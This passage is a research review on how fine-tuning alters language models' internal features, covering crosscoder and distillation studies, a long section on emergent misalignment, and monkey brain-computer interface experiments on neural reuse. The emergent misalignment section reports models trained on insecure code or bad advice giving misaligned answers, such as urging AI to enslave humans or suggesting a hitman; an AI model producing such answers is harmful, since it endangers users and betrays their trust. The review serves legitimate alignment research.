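Shi, Han and colleagues make the strongest claim for new features in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026). They trained the same starting models on the same 47,000 maths problems, using either supervised training on a larger model's solutions or reinforcement learning. The supervised models had many features with relative norms above 0.8, some close to 1, while the reinforcement learning models had very few. Features unique to the supervised models appeared early and mostly stayed, whereas the most distinctive features in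 reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end of training.

The crosscoders in this study used an L1 penalty, so shrinkage may have inflated the number of new features. The penalty was the same for both training methods, so it alone can't explain why they differ. But the more a feature's strength changes, the more likely the penalty is to push the weaker model's direction to zero. The crosscoder could therefore classify more features as new after supervised training even if that training only reweighted existing features more strongly than the other method did. The supervised runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Repeating it with BatchTopK crosscoders and the multiplier test from Minder and colleagues would show how many of these features are actually new.

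Shi and colleagues also looked for features that help reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects. They took questions that the starting model got wrong and the trained model got right, and selected the features that were consistently stronger in the trained model (50 for one model and 16 for another). Setting these features to a fixed high value let the starting models answer 12.5% to 55.6% of such questions correctly. They conclude that the starting models already had the necessary knowledge.

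The best of these results is hard to explain by chance, but the lower ones aren't. On LogiQA, a logic test that wasn't used to select the features, the starting models answered 23% and 24% of the questions correctly after the change. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25%. As in the transplant experiment by Harrasse and colleagues, the starting models had already failed every question, so a fair comparison would raise randomly chosen entries by the same amount.

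### How often a student uses its features

A crosscoder computes one strength per feature for both models, so it can't show how often each model uses the feature. Yu, Ye and colleagues (not the Yu and colleagues who studied backdoors) addressed this in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026). They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three models from on-policy distillation: the teacher, and the student before and after it learned from the teacher's predictions.

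To encode one version of the student, they put its activation into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. They did the same with the other version and compared the two codes. This swap is necessary because the two versions' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training the crosscoder fixes the sum of the two student encoders fairly well but leaves their difference close to its random starting value. Using the same activation in both inputs cancels that difference.

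They applied this to one 1.5-billion-parameter student and three teachers. The table shows the student's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, and the share of its frequently active features whose rate of use changed by less than 20%.

| Teacher | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Share of teacher's lead recovered (%) | Features with little change in use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
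| JustRL, 1.5B | 41.6 | 56.6 | 80 | 98.2 |
| Skywork, 7B | 41.6 | 49.4 | 26 | 99.6 |
| R1, 7B | 41.6 | 43.5 | 9 | 99.4 |

Over about three million tokens, every feature that was active at least ten times in one version was active at least once in the other. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were largely their own, and the student acquired none of them. The JustRL row is the most informative because the student improved by 15 points. In the R1 row, the student hardly learned anything, so it isn't surprising that its features were stable.

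With JustRL as the teacher, many of the features that changed most are active on words where the model's output can continue in different ways. A feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the 34% reduction in the teacher. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often, compared with 52% more often in the teacher. These are good examples of reweighting because the student moved towards the teacher's use of features they share.

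The overall stability is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages, because a feature can be active equally often but on different text. Training could rewire a feature that responds to questions about money so that it responds to questions about Tuesday, without changing how often it is active. With JustRL, about 12% of the features active in either version on a typical token were active in only one of them. Checking what triggers those features before and after training would show whether any had acquired a new role.

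The crosscoder could also miss a small new feature. With JustRL, the difference between the student's activations before and after distillation is 12% of their length, or about 1.4% of their squared length. The dictionary leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained, so the whole change could fall within the error. Kassem and colleagues added the delta loss because of this bias. The results make it unlikely that distillation created many large, frequent features, but they provide little evidence about rare or weak ones.

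Yu and colleagues also studied a short round of supervised training before distillation, using 704 of the teacher's own solutions. This training produced no features exclusive to the student, which contradicts the pattern Shi and colleagues found for supervised training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the source of the solutions matters, since theirs came from the same teacher used for distillation. The type of crosscoder and the much smaller dataset could also explain the difference.

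To test whether changes in existing features account for the benefit of this preparation, they computed how it changed the student's code at each token. They converted that change back into an activation difference and added it to a student distilled without the preparation. Its accuracy on 100 competition problems rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the prepared student's 21.9%. Subtracting the change from the prepared student lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. Neither effect appeared when they assigned the same changes to the wrong features.

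This is better evidence for reweighting than stable rates of use are, because the benefit depends on which dictionary entries change. It is not conclusive, because the correction at each token comes from running the prepared student and may contain information about the solution. The same concern applies to the reasoning model in the hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built. A stricter test of reweighting would apply a fixed adjustment to each feature, chosen in advance, without using the prepared student.

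## Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

If a few thousand examples on one subject change a model's answers on every subject, training has probably changed something the model uses everywhere. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of this, and researchers still disagree about what training changes to cause it.

### Insecure code and its controls

The first report of the effect appeared in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and add new ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On eight questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never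 did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman. After the same training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

The 20% figure comes from selected questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates also shift substantially when a different judge model or threshold is used to score the same outputs, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

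Betley and colleagues used three controls. One model learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for the flaws, for instance for a security class. None became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because the answers were the same and only the apparent reason for writing them differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent causes the misalignment to spread.

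Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues also trained a raw pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the two kinds of code. It answered everything with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web program. The version trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, unlike the version trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice made a GPT-4o model without safety training about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

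### How breadth points to something shared

A small example shows how training on one subject can affect another. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be a model's tendencies to give bad answers about money and about medicine:

*b*₁ = *w*₁*s* + *u*₁

*b*₂ = *w*₂*s* + *u*₂

Here *s* is a variable that both subjects use, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ each affect only one subject. Suppose training raises *b*₁ while the *w*s stay fixed. The gradient of *b*₁ is *w*₁ for *s*, 1 for *u*₁ and 0 for *u*₂. A small step of size η therefore raises *b*₁ by η(*w*₁² + 1) and *b*₂ by η*w*₁*w*₂. If both *w*s are 3, the increases are 10η and 9η, so medicine changes 90% as much as money, although no training example mentioned medicine. If both *w*s are 0.1, medicine changes only 1% as much.

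The broad change is also smaller. Raising *b*₁ by 1 through *u*₁ alone requires a change of length 1, while using *s* as well reduces the length to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The data doesn't penalise the effect on medicine, so nothing pushes training towards the larger change.

Examples about money produce no gradient for *w*₂, so the link between *s* and medicine must have existed before fine-tuning. This is why a broad change in behaviour is evidence of reuse. The evidence is weaker in a real network because different subjects share many of the same weights. A change that helps with one subject may accidentally disturb another, even if the network has no shared variable for bad behaviour.

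### The persona account

Pretraining text comes from many writers, and a writer's traits tend to be correlated. Someone who gives reckless advice about money is probably more likely than average to give reckless advice about medicine. A model can therefore predict text better if it represents what kind of person is writing. According to the persona account, fine-tuning on bad examples shifts this representation, which changes the model's behaviour on every subject because the model uses the same representation for all of them.

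Training can be seen as inference about what kind of person writes the assistant's answers. Suppose the odds that this person is reckless start at 1 to 999, and a reckless person is twice as likely as a careful one to give each bad answer. Ten bad answers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, careful and reckless people are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, although it doesn't calculate these odds.

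Wang and colleagues looked for representations of this kind with their dictionary for GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after training it on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most. They then used steering to find the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

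In mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This fits reweighting, in which a feature can strengthen gradually before behaviour changes.

This dictionary was built before the fine-tune, so it could not have revealed a new feature. Different datasets also led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any one feature, so a single evil character is too simple an explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models, compared with controls, seems to represent the helpful assistant, and strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%. Narrow training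 may therefore weaken the model's usual character as well as strengthen a bad one.

### Shared directions and shared heads

If different bad datasets strengthen the same persona, they should change a model's activations in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pairs of these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8.

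Haseeb and Tahir also found shared components. Besides their financial-advice model, they trained one on bad medical advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each model, they copied the output of each of 368 attention heads into the starting model and ranked the heads by how far this moved that model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, the expected number would be about 0.001.

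Copying these three heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another produced, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore function similarly in the three models. However, all three models started from the same weights and learned from advice in the same format, so the heads may carry something less general than a persona.

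In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues later asked why training finds a broad solution, and compared it with one confined to the training task. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the broad solution is more stable, has a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. The example with *s* and *u* shows one way this could happen, since a strong shared variable achieves the same result with a smaller change.

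In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the wider effects of training a model on risky financial advice by varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They looked for runs that had learned the advice at least as well as another run but remained better aligned. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, the largest alignment advantage they found was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100. However, changing the learning rate is a mild intervention and doesn't directly train the model to keep its other answers unchanged.

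### Persona features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, which made the models give misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They then compared each model with a version trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject alone would mostly cancel out.

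The researchers steered the well-behaved versions of the models with 126 features chosen for their apparent connection to misconduct. About 20% of these features caused misaligned answers while leaving most answers coherent. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. As a control, features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect. The size of a feature's change didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause, so a list of the most strengthened features can't identify the cause by itself.

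Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. To test whether such text could cause misalignment, they removed web clutter from the documents, had a model write a user request for each, and fine-tuned on up to 1,000 of these pairs. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new requests and answers inspired by the documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Requests and answers inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0% in the same setting, so the content of the documents also mattered.

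Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind an existing persona to the assistant role. That would be rewiring, because the start of the assistant's turn would become a new input to the persona feature. Pure reweighting would also make the feature respond more strongly to villains in stories, so comparing its activity on ordinary fiction before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish the two.

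Human-written data can cause broad misalignment in other settings. Zhang and colleagues trained models on forum answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The forum answers were written in response to questions, while the web documents in Vetter's experiment had requests added afterwards. This difference in format is a better explanation for the failure in that experiment than human authorship.

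### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested the persona account with directions extracted from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral instruction, then read the same answer twice, once under an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once under one describing the speaker as cautious. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects.

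The persona subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 4/5,120, or 0.0008, for random subspaces. That baseline is easy to exceed, and subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. The more informative result is that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activations on every pass during training on bad advice. If the columns of *P* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the operation replaces each activation *h* with

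*h* − *PP*ᵀ*h*

In other experiments, Nadaf added the subspace to the untouched model or kept the weight updates from writing into it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0 | 27.7 without removal, 27.5 with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the untouched model | up to 45.4 | no misalignment with a random vector |
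| Remove the subspace from weight updates during training | 26.6 | 26.7 without removal |

The first two rows are good evidence that a structure already in the starting model can carry broad misalignment. Nadaf saved the subspace before training any misaligned model, so the result doesn't rely on assuming that a direction found in a misaligned model was there before training. The result also held when Nadaf left in place the part of the subspace that overlaps with the model's usual assistant character.

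However, the bad advice on the training subject disappeared too, with its score falling from 0.902 to 0.000. This may be because bad advice about one subject is itself an expression of the persona, as the persona account would suggest. But the intervention may also have left the model unable to represent any bad character, or to learn from the data at all, in which case there was no bad behaviour to spread. A model that still gave bad advice on the training subject but behaved well elsewhere would have been much better evidence about why the behaviour spreads. The random control is also fairly weak because a random subspace carries much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace.

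Removing the subspace only after training reduced misalignment by 36%. The fine-tuned model may have other ways to produce the behaviour, or removing the subspace after training may simply be less effective. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes by removing a similar direction during training. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction instead of removing it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%.

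The failure of the weight intervention in the table has a plausible explanation. Suppose a matrix *W* writes into the residual stream and training changes it by Δ*W*. The filter ensures that *P*ᵀΔ*W* = 0, so the part of the output inside the subspace is

*P*ᵀ(*W* + Δ*W*)*h* = *P*ᵀ*Wh*

The output of *W* along the persona direction can still grow if its input *h* changes. Updates in earlier layers can change *h* so that the old weights in *W* write more of the persona direction. Training would then reuse the old connection into the subspace while changing what activates it. Nadaf did not test this explanation, but it shows how a persona can become active without any weight change along that direction.

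Nadaf's results come from a single 14-billion-parameter model that was already chat-trained, so the subspace could date from either pretraining or chat training. The main control from Betley and colleagues, an educational version of the same insecure code, also failed in this model. After training on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

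### Rival explanations

Four other accounts explain breadth without relying only on a stronger bad persona.

| Account | Why bad behaviour spreads | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | training shifts an existing representation of the writer | apparent intent matters, even when the answers are identical |
| Similarity | the model treats similar prompts similarly | misalignment fades on prompts unlike the training data |
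| Persona-model collapse | the model loses distinctions between characters | all role-play becomes cruder and less consistent |
| Superposition | the directions of different features overlap | spread depends on the angle between features |
| Side effects of optimization | useful updates also disturb other behaviour | harmless training causes much of the same drift |

Li and colleagues argue that the effects of narrow training spread to other prompts according to their similarity to the training data. They ran the starting model on 822 user prompts and measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average for the training prompts. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

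Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. If the correlations were calculated from these averages, as the description suggests, they overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. With a linear trend and independent noise, a correlation of about 0.23 across individual prompts would rise to 0.73 after averaging in groups of 20. They also chose the best layer for each model, although they found the pattern in many layers.

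Changing the format gives stronger evidence against a persona that switches on equally for every prompt. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while preserving the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Betley and colleagues had also found more misalignment when their questions asked for answers in a format close to that of the training data.

Li and colleagues also found evidence against a single shared misalignment direction. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The directions could partly reflect the difference between code and prose, but that increase is hard to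 reconcile with a single direction behind every case.

The similarity and persona explanations are compatible, since similarity could determine which prompts activate a persona and the persona could determine what the answers are like. Similarity alone does not easily explain the educational control, where the subject and the answers stayed the same but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil, and found that only the fine-tuned ones consistently became less harmful as prompts moved further from the training data. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona on every prompt, but training could still connect a persona to certain kinds of prompt.

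Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages the machinery a model uses to tell characters apart. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The consistency of repeated answers to the same question, by their measure, also fell by an average of 75% across four models after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Most of that loss could therefore come from fine-tuning in general.

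They also measured how many directions carry the differences between 1,000 characters in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. If λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*, the effective number of directions is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

In the final layer, this number fell 10.5% after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure-code training. Averaged over all layers, the two falls differed by only about half a percentage point.

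Strengthening one existing feature can lower the effective number of directions, so a lower number does not prove that the model lost any characters. If ten directions each have a variance of 1, the effective number is 10. If one variance grows to 3 and the others stay the same, it falls to 12²/18, or 8. Costa and Vicente have a better argument against the idea that fine-tuning selects an existing villainous character. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness low, but the models trained on insecure code still rated them high.

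If collapse destroyed the distinctions between characters, a misaligned model should be slow to recover. Wang and colleagues found that 35 updates with four examples each removed nearly all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Good health advice worked almost as well as secure code, which suggests that much of the original assistant remained. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that rapid recovery largely disappeared in their own experiments once they controlled for answer length. Nadaf replies that the difference in length came from the safe answers Rao and Gong's team generated for its tests, so the criticism may not apply to earlier results.

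In the superposition account, a model has more features than dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 5 units along one adds 1 unit along the other. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues, who found that datasets were more likely to cause emergent misalignment when their features lay close to toxic ones. Closeness alone can't distinguish this account from the persona account, because features with related meanings often have similar directions too. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a dataset whose features are close to toxic ones but unrelated in meaning.

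Some of Nadaf's results support the explanation that broad changes in behaviour are side effects of optimization. Nadaf measured whether the first training update would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to good ones. Insecure code pushed in this direction slightly more than its educational version, by about 7% of the effect they shared. But ordinary, harmless chat data pushed harder than insecure code (cosine similarity of 0.0233 versus 0.0192), and insecure code that no longer matched its requests pushed harder still (0.0316). Most of the initial push therefore does not depend on bad intent in the training data.

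The behaviour of fully trained models favours the persona account more clearly. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four subjects and another on the same amount of harmless data with the same spread. Both kinds of training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by similar amounts, 128 and 115, but 26.9% of the first model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% of the second's. Side effects can account for much of the change in probabilities, but not for this difference in what the models wrote.

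The accounts also lead to different predictions about spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. On the persona account, several subjects together should give stronger evidence of a bad author. If breadth is only a side effect, spreading the data should weaken the effect. Nadaf found that mixing four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers slightly more than adding together four separately trained weight changes did. But the result reversed when the measure also included the probability of good answers. The rate of misaligned answers was also not reliably higher than with one subject, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

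### Broad changes from harmless data

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced the term "weird generalization" for cases where a narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data turns into a broader one, which need not be harmful. Such cases can help distinguish between the accounts. If a model learns one harmless habit of a particular kind of author and then shows that author's other harmless traits, the persona account would explain the change, but lost safety training or a general collapse of characters would not.

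Training on data that looks harmless can still cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from which a reader could infer something about whoever chose them. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question required a format similar to the training data. Training on sequences written without the instruction, or under an instruction to be helpful, had almost no such effect.

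In another 2025 experiment, Woodruff found that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues compared the resulting direction in a Qwen model with the direction from bad medical advice and found an average cosine similarity of 0.80. When they rewrote the preferences as code, the similarity fell to −0.12. A shared persona could explain the high similarity, but the drop suggests that much of it came from the conversational format.

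In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on upvoted chemistry answers caused some broad misalignment, which is harder for the persona account to explain. Readers had judged these answers the best available, so there is little reason to infer a malicious or careless author. The blunt forum style may weaken the assistant's usual character, or the updates may disturb other behaviour by accident. Rewriting the same answers in the model's own style would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would keep the chemistry but remove the change of voice.

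## How brains reuse existing activity patterns when they learn

Neuroscientists study a similar question in animals. When a monkey learns a task, its neurons may start to fire in new combinations, or the monkey may use familiar combinations for a new purpose. Brains and language models learn in very different ways, but in some monkey experiments the researchers decide beforehand whether familiar combinations are enough to solve the task, which is a control that fine-tuning studies usually lack.

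Researchers study this with a brain-computer interface, a device that records neurons and uses their activity to move something, such as a cursor on a screen. When a monkey reaches with its arm, nobody knows exactly how activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, produces the motion. With an interface, the researchers write the formula, called the mapping, that turns activity into cursor movement, so they know how each pattern of activity will move the cursor. They can also change the mapping and watch the monkey adapt.

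### Mappings inside and outside the manifold

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to any of eight targets using signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. They call the signal from one electrode a unit. The units didn't vary independently, because neurons in a network share inputs and excite or inhibit one another. Ten patterns of joint activity captured most of what the units did together:

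*u* = *z*₁*m*₁ + *z*₂*m*₂ + … + *z*₁₀*m*₁₀ + noise

Here *u* is the activity of each unit over 45 milliseconds, relative to that unit's average. Each *m* is a fixed pattern across the units, and each *z* is the strength of that pattern at that moment. The intrinsic manifold is the set of all combinations of the ten patterns. Despite its name, it is a flat ten-dimensional subspace of a space with about 90 dimensions.

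The mapping first converted the units' activity into the ten strengths, then converted the strengths into horizontal and vertical cursor velocity. Sadtler and colleagues shuffled the ten strengths before the second step to make a mapping that stayed inside the manifold, and shuffled the units before the first step to make one that went outside it.

An example with three neurons shows the difference. Suppose the first and third neurons always change together, by an amount *p*, while the second changes by *q*. Their activity is then (*p*, *q*, *p*), and the manifold is a plane. Writing *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ for the activity of the three neurons, the researchers could use any of these mappings:

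| Mapping | Cursor velocity | Velocity with normal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (*r*₁ + *r*₃)/2 | *p* |
| Changed, inside the manifold | *r*₂ | *q* |
| Changed, outside the manifold | (*r*₁ − *r*₃)/2 | 0 |

With the second mapping, the monkey can control the cursor by varying *q*, which it could already do. With the third, the cursor doesn't move until the first and third neurons change by different amounts. The outside mappings used in the experiment were less extreme, because Sadtler and colleagues chose ones that left the monkeys some control at the start.

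In each session, a monkey used the original mapping for a few hundred trials and then a changed one for another 400 or 600. The monkeys generally regained good control of the cursor in the 42 sessions with inside mappings, but their performance stayed poor in the 54 sessions with outside mappings. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for a return to normal performance. Scores were higher for inside mappings in both monkeys (*p* < 10⁻⁶ for one and *p* < 10⁻³ for the other). Basing each score on the best block of 50 trials probably raised the scores for both kinds of mapping, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

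When the original mapping came back, the monkeys briefly performed worse if they had been using an inside mapping, evidently because they had to undo what they had learned. There was no such dip after an outside mapping, which suggests they had learned little or nothing. The monkeys did not get better at learning new mappings during the study.

Sadtler and colleagues checked whether the outside mappings were harder in some other way. Both kinds of mapping caused a similar initial drop in performance, lay at similar angles to the original mapping and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units. For the first monkey, though, the outside mappings shuffled 39 units on average, which left a larger space of possible solutions to search. For the second monkey, the researchers shuffled the units in ten groups, which gave 3,628,800 possible mappings of either kind, and the difference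 in learning remained.

The manifold is less complete than the word "intrinsic" suggests. The researchers estimated it each day from about 1,400 samples of 45 milliseconds, or roughly one minute of activity in a single task. Feulner and Clopath (2021) point out in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* that most experimental tasks are themselves low-dimensional, which can make neural activity look simpler than it is. The monkeys might produce patterns outside the manifold during other activities, such as peeling fruit. The experiment shows that they couldn't readily produce such patterns for this task within a session, but not that their brains had never produced them.

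The choice of method also affects which patterns researchers identify. Kalaska (2019) writes in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of motor cortex research, that methods for finding shared patterns make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from the same recordings. Many favour patterns that account for a lot of the variation in activity, but these are not necessarily the most informative. In one experiment Kalaska describes, monkeys reached for and grasped objects in different places, and activity specific to a particular movement accounted for only about a third as much variation as activity common to all movements.

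### Old patterns for new intentions

Researchers from the same laboratories later examined how monkeys learned the inside mappings. They analysed 48 sessions from three monkeys, including the two in the first study, and compared the activity with three possible strategies. The best strategy would be to produce new patterns inside the manifold that push the cursor strongly in the required directions. A monkey might instead make each of the ten patterns more or less variable to compensate for its changed effect on the cursor. Or it might keep the same set of patterns and use them for different intended movements, which neuroscientists call reassociation.

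The recordings fitted reassociation. After one or two hours of learning, the activity patterns were much the same overall, but those a monkey had used when it wanted to move the cursor in one direction now appeared when it wanted to move it in another. Reassociation also predicted how quickly the monkeys would reach the targets. They remained slower than with the original mapping, and much slower than the best strategy would have allowed.

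The patterns for each direction of movement changed by much more than a small shift towards the best strategy would produce. A shift of only about 15% of the way could have achieved the same improvement, and it might have been hard to see in the whole set of patterns. Sessions where the monkeys learned more did show slight signs of the best strategy, so reassociation accounts for most of the learning but perhaps not all of it.

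In the terms used here for fine-tuning, reassociation resembles rewiring because it gives an existing intention a new connection to an existing pattern. However, it may not require new connections in the motor cortex. If a changed mapping sends the cursor 30 degrees too far to the right, the monkey can aim 30 degrees to the left. Another part of the brain would then send the motor cortex a different input, and the motor cortex would respond as it always had. Feulner and Clopath mention work by Menendez and Latham that explores this possibility.

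Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, studied a task of this kind. Two monkeys moved a cursor in three-dimensional virtual reality. After 160 trials, the researchers rotated the cursor's movement by 30 degrees for the next 300 trials. They recorded from the motor cortex, the neighbouring premotor cortex and a region of the parietal cortex further back in the brain. Only some of the recorded neurons controlled the cursor, and in some sessions the parietal neurons had no influence on it.

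The neurons that didn't control the cursor changed too, including those in the parietal cortex. Their activity reflected the corrected command more than the rotated movement on the screen. These neurons would not be expected to change if learning had adjusted only the ones that controlled the cursor, so Ferrea and colleagues suggest that adaptation involves a large network spanning both regions. The result is easiest to explain if learning altered something the neurons share, such as the intended direction of movement.

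Emergent misalignment may likewise spread through something shared. But fine-tuning always changes weights, whereas a monkey that adapts by aiming elsewhere may not need to change any synapses in the motor cortex. The best parallel to the monkey's fast adaptation may therefore be a new instruction in the prompt, which can change a model's answers without changing its weights. The recordings can't rule out that synapses changed as well, however.

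### Changes that outlast the task

Learning one movement can also change the brain activity for other movements. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) trained monkeys to reach with their own arms while a force pushed the hand sideways. The force changed the arm movements needed for reaches in some directions but not others. They examined activity in the motor cortex just before each reach. Kalaska explains that this preparatory activity helps determine the coming movement but doesn't itself make the muscles contract.

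Along some directions in the space of neural activity, existing patterns became associated with new movements, but only for the reaches that the force altered. Activity also shifted along another direction, nearly at right angles to these, by the same amount before every reach. This shift persisted after the researchers removed the force, while the monkeys' movements gradually returned to normal. Sun and colleagues conclude that, unlike in earlier studies of short-term learning, the monkeys formed new patterns of activity.

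An equal shift before every reach is similar to adding a steering vector, and resembles the average activation difference that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text. In both cases, narrow training leaves a trace where the learned behaviour isn't needed. The combination of old activity and shift may well be new, but the shift itself could be an existing signal, such as one that prepares the motor cortex for resistance. The shift remained after the force was removed, so it isn't simply a response to the force. Recordings alone also don't show what the shift does in the monkeys' brains.

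Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, found that when monkeys learned a new task with a brain-computer interface, the neural activity they used for a familiar task changed. It became better suited to the new task without hurting their performance on the familiar one.

This is possible because many patterns of activity move the cursor in the same way. If ten strengths determine two velocities, at least eight independent directions of change have no effect on the cursor. Suppose the old mapping responds only to the first strength and the new one only to the second. The activity (1, 0) then works only for the old mapping, but (1, 1) works for both. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is a large change in activity that a researcher would miss by testing only the old behaviour.

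### New patterns after days of practice

Sadtler and colleagues suspected that monkeys could learn outside mappings if they had more time. A 2019 follow-up with Emily Oby as first author, *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, confirmed this. According to the researchers' summary in Bownds's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019), the monkeys began to show new patterns over several days of practice, and these enabled them to control the cursor. Feulner and Clopath describe the training as progressive, so the monkeys didn't have to master a difficult mapping all at once.

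This is the best evidence from these experiments that learning can extend the set of patterns a group of neurons produces. The researchers knew how each pattern moved the cursor, so they could tell that the new patterns were useful and not just a side effect of practice or of drift in the recordings. Connecting a change in activity to an improvement in performance is much harder in an ordinary study of skill learning.

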